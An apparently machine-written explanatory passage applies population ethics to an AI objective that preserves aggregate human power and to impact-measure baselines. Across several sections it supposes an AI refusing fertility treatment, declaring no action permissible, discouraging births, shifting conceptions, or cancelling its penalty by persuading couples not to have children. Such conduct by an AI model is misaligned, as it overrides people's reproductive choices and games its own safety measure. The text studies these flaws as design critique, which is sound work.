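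They also define *sequential P-efficiency*, which makes the present generation as well off as possible and counts later generations only to break ties. In the resource case, it selects only the outcome where the child has 2 bits.

A-efficiency has the additional problem that sometimes no outcome passes the test. Suppose a couple will have two of three possible children, and the parents fare the same whichever two they have:

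- In the first plan, Ana has 8 bits and Ben has 5.
- In the second plan, Ben has 8 bits and Cleo has 5.
- In the third plan, Cleo has 8 bits and Ana has 5.

Moving from the first plan to the second benefits Ben, the only child in both. Moving to the third benefits Cleo, and moving back to the first benefits Ana. An AI that followed A-improvements would cycle through the three plans endlessly. Such cases may be rare, since the 2007 *Supplement to “Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth”* proves that A-efficient outcomes exist generically (in all but exceptional cases).

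### Broome's argument against neutrality

Even if nobody else is affected, neutrality about adding people is difficult to state consistently. Broome argues with three populations, which could have these levels of power:

- A has two people with 8 bits each.
- B has the same two people and a third with 6 bits.
- C has the same three people as B, but the third has 9 bits.

If neutrality means that adding the third person leaves the outcome equally good, then B and C are each as good as A, and so as good as each other. But B and C contain the same people, and the third person has 3 bits more in C while nobody has less, so C is better. At most one level of power can therefore be neutral in this sense, and that level is a critical level.

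This matters for an AI like Heitzig and Potham's, which gives each option a single number. A can't have the same number as both B and C if C's number is higher than B's. An AI that counts only the first two people avoids the contradiction by giving all three options the same number. It is then indifferent between 6 and 9 bits for the third person, even when the extra 3 bits take nothing from anyone else. Breaking ties in the child's favour would solve this case, but not the forest case, where a better life for the child means one of the adults loses one bit.

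Most people think it wrong to have a child who is certain to live a short life of misery, so some defenders of neutrality would apply it only to lives that are good enough. The argument still holds under that restriction if 6 and 9 bits are both good enough. A more promising restriction applies neutrality to what people ought to do, but not to which outcome is better. A couple may then choose either A or C, but they may not choose B when they could have had C. Dasgupta's two stages give this answer when t is 0. The couple's choices then violate a standard consistency condition, since B would be acceptable if C were not available, but Broome sees no harm in that because intuition requires it. In 2005, after rejecting neutrality as a view about goodness, Broome still allowed that it might be defensible as a view about responsibility.

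The other main reply accepts that the populations are incomparable. A is neither better nor worse than B or C, nor equally good, so nothing follows about how B compares with C. Broome considered this the best hope in 1996, although he worried about cases that combine additions. If adding someone with a good life is neutral and adding someone with a bad life is a loss, adding both should be a loss, but the theory can leave that combination unranked.

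By 2005 he had concluded that such neutrality is "greedy", because it cancels out real harms. Suppose B now has two people with 8 bits each and a newcomer with 5, and C has the same three people with 8, 7 and 7 bits. C is better than B under both maximin and the soft minimum, so if B is not worse than A, C can't be worse than A either. Yet moving from A to C takes a bit from one of the original people, and the only other change is a supposedly neutral addition.

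Broome's main example is climate change. It will kill huge numbers of people, and it will also change who has children and how many, which affects every later generation. If adding a person is neutral across a wide range of lives, these population changes would probably leave the outcomes with and without climate change unranked, so nobody could call climate change bad. Broome finds this absurd. Similarly, an AI that may do anything that doesn't make the outcome worse could adopt a policy that weakens everybody, as long as the policy also changes the number of births enough.

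Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. In his view, two outcomes are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one, which explains why a couple may reasonably choose to have a child or not. This clearer account of incomparability suggests that an AI should leave the decision to the people whose preferences are permissible, but it doesn't settle what the AI should do when a birth is accompanied by harm to a third party.

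### Options that contain different people

Small changes in timing affect who exists, because a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. This creates the *non-identity problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that it has been a central difficulty for principles that judge acts by their effects on particular people.

Suppose felling the forest brings the couple work, and they have their child a year earlier than they otherwise would. That child is Ana, with 2 bits, whereas leaving the forest standing leads to Ben, with 8. Neither child exists in both options, so an AI that counts only common people ignores both and fells the forest. Nobody can complain that this made Ana worse off, since she would not have existed otherwise. Over a century, any large housing or transport policy changes who meets whom, and eventually almost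 no later people exist in both options. Counting common people then gives the same answers as counting present people.

It could also let an AI remove a child's protection by accident or on purpose. An AI that manages clinic appointments or work schedules could shift a conception by a few weeks, and the child would drop out of its comparison.

Broome shows that the problem also affects Dasgupta's procedure, which can change its recommendation when a different child with the same wellbeing replaces the original one. Grouping options by the number of people would fix this, but people grouped only by number don't form a community, so Dasgupta could no longer justify the procedure by the special claims that members of a community have on one another. This objection is weaker for an AI designer, who may have other reasons for the procedure. Heitzig and Potham already require that the score depend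 only on how much power people have and not on who has it. If the AI treats "the couple's first child" as one position, whoever fills it, the child has 2 bits in one option and 8 in the other, and the AI conserves the forest. Options with different numbers of children still leave some positions empty, so the designer again has to decide what an empty position is worth.

### A floor under humanity's power

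In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham give a precise version of their rule that long-term human power must not decrease, for an AI whose main job is to assist the person it works for. An action is permissible only if

expected value of −2^(−L) after the action ≥ −2^(−ηP) / (1 − γ)

L is long-term aggregate power, P is aggregate power now, and γ is the robot's discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of a future in which aggregate power stays at its present level forever.

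Because P is the unaveraged soft minimum, population growth can breach this limit even when nobody loses power. Suppose the village grows from 1,000 people to 1,100 next year and then stays at that size. Suppose also that everyone, including the newcomers, always has 10 bits of power. At ξ = 1, P drops by 0.14 bits and stays there, which breaches the limit. To satisfy the limit, the number of goals each villager can attain would have to rise from 1,024 to about 1,126. At ξ = 10, that number would have to rise by only about 1 percent.

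If the AI can neither slow the growth nor raise everyone's power that fast, no action is permissible, including doing nothing. If it can slow the growth, the only permissible actions might be ones that slow it. An assistant that prepares tax returns might then be allowed to prepare them only if it also discourages births.

The limit can also be too weak. It is based on aggregate power at the moment of choice, so it loosens whenever a weak person arrives. Suppose a child with 0 bits has just been born in the village. As the child grows up, its term in the sum shrinks almost to nothing, and the AI may let the adults' power fall until their terms make up the difference. By the time the child is as powerful as the adults, each adult could have dropped from 1,024 attainable goals to about 506 without the AI ever breaching the limit. In a large population with a steady birth rate, these ups and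 downs would mostly cancel out, but growth would still count against the AI.

With the averaged soft minimum, population growth alone would no longer breach the limit, but a baby boom still would if infants have little power. Applying the limit only to present people avoids that too. But those people will all eventually die, and if the dead stay on the list at 0 bits, the group's aggregate power will fall no matter how well the AI behaves.

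### Comparing with what would have happened

If the AI were scored only on the changes it causes, ageing and ordinary population growth would not hurt its score. Heitzig and Potham mention earlier proposals of this kind, called *impact measures*, which penalize an AI for moving the world away from a baseline. Two of them, attainable utility preservation and reachability analysis, measure from the AI's own perspective what its actions rule out. The same idea can be applied to human power by comparing P after an action with what P would have been if the AI had done nothing.

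Births that would happen anyway then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The table shows how three versions of the penalty treat births and a cure in the village at ξ = 1, assuming a newborn has 0 bits of power. The cure raises an adult's power from 0 bits to 10 and changes nobody else's.

| What the AI does | Change in P (bits) | Penalty for lowering P | Penalty for any change in P | Penalty for losses to people who exist either way |
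|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets an expected birth happen | 0 | none | none | none |
| Helps an infertile couple conceive | −1.02 | yes | yes | none |
| Talks a couple out of a child | +1.02 | none | yes | none |
| Cures a powerless villager | +1.02 | none | yes | none |

A penalty for lowering P makes the AI refuse fertility treatment and leaves it free to discourage births. A penalty for any change in P stops it from interfering with births in either direction, but also from curing the sick. If the AI is penalized only for power lost by people who exist in both outcomes, a child who would exist in only one gives it no reason to help or hinder the birth. Removing the parents' choice would still be penalized, as would a birth that reduced the neighbours' power. Talking the couple out of having a child would not be penalized if it left all their options open.

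The results also depend on what "doing nothing" means. If another clinic would treat the couple, the child exists in the baseline, so even a penalty for lowering P doesn't apply. If the AI runs the only clinic, the birth counts as a change it caused. Once AI systems also manage much of the food supply and medicine, a world in which they did nothing might have far fewer births, so nearly every child would count as a change the AI had caused. With a baseline fixed in advance, an AI that helped one couple have a child could also cancel the penalty by persuading another couple not to have a child they would otherwise have had.

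A baseline favours whatever would have happened by default. In the forest case, the child exists either way. If conserving is the default, felling takes 6 bits from the child and the AI incurs a penalty. If felling is the default, conserving takes 1 bit from an adult, and an AI that must avoid every loss will let the felling go ahead. If the AI weighed losses with the soft minimum instead, the child's larger gain would outweigh the adult's loss, but only if the same child exists with and without the felling. If the felling changes when the couple conceive, a different child is born, so the AI drops both possible children from the comparison and fells the forest.
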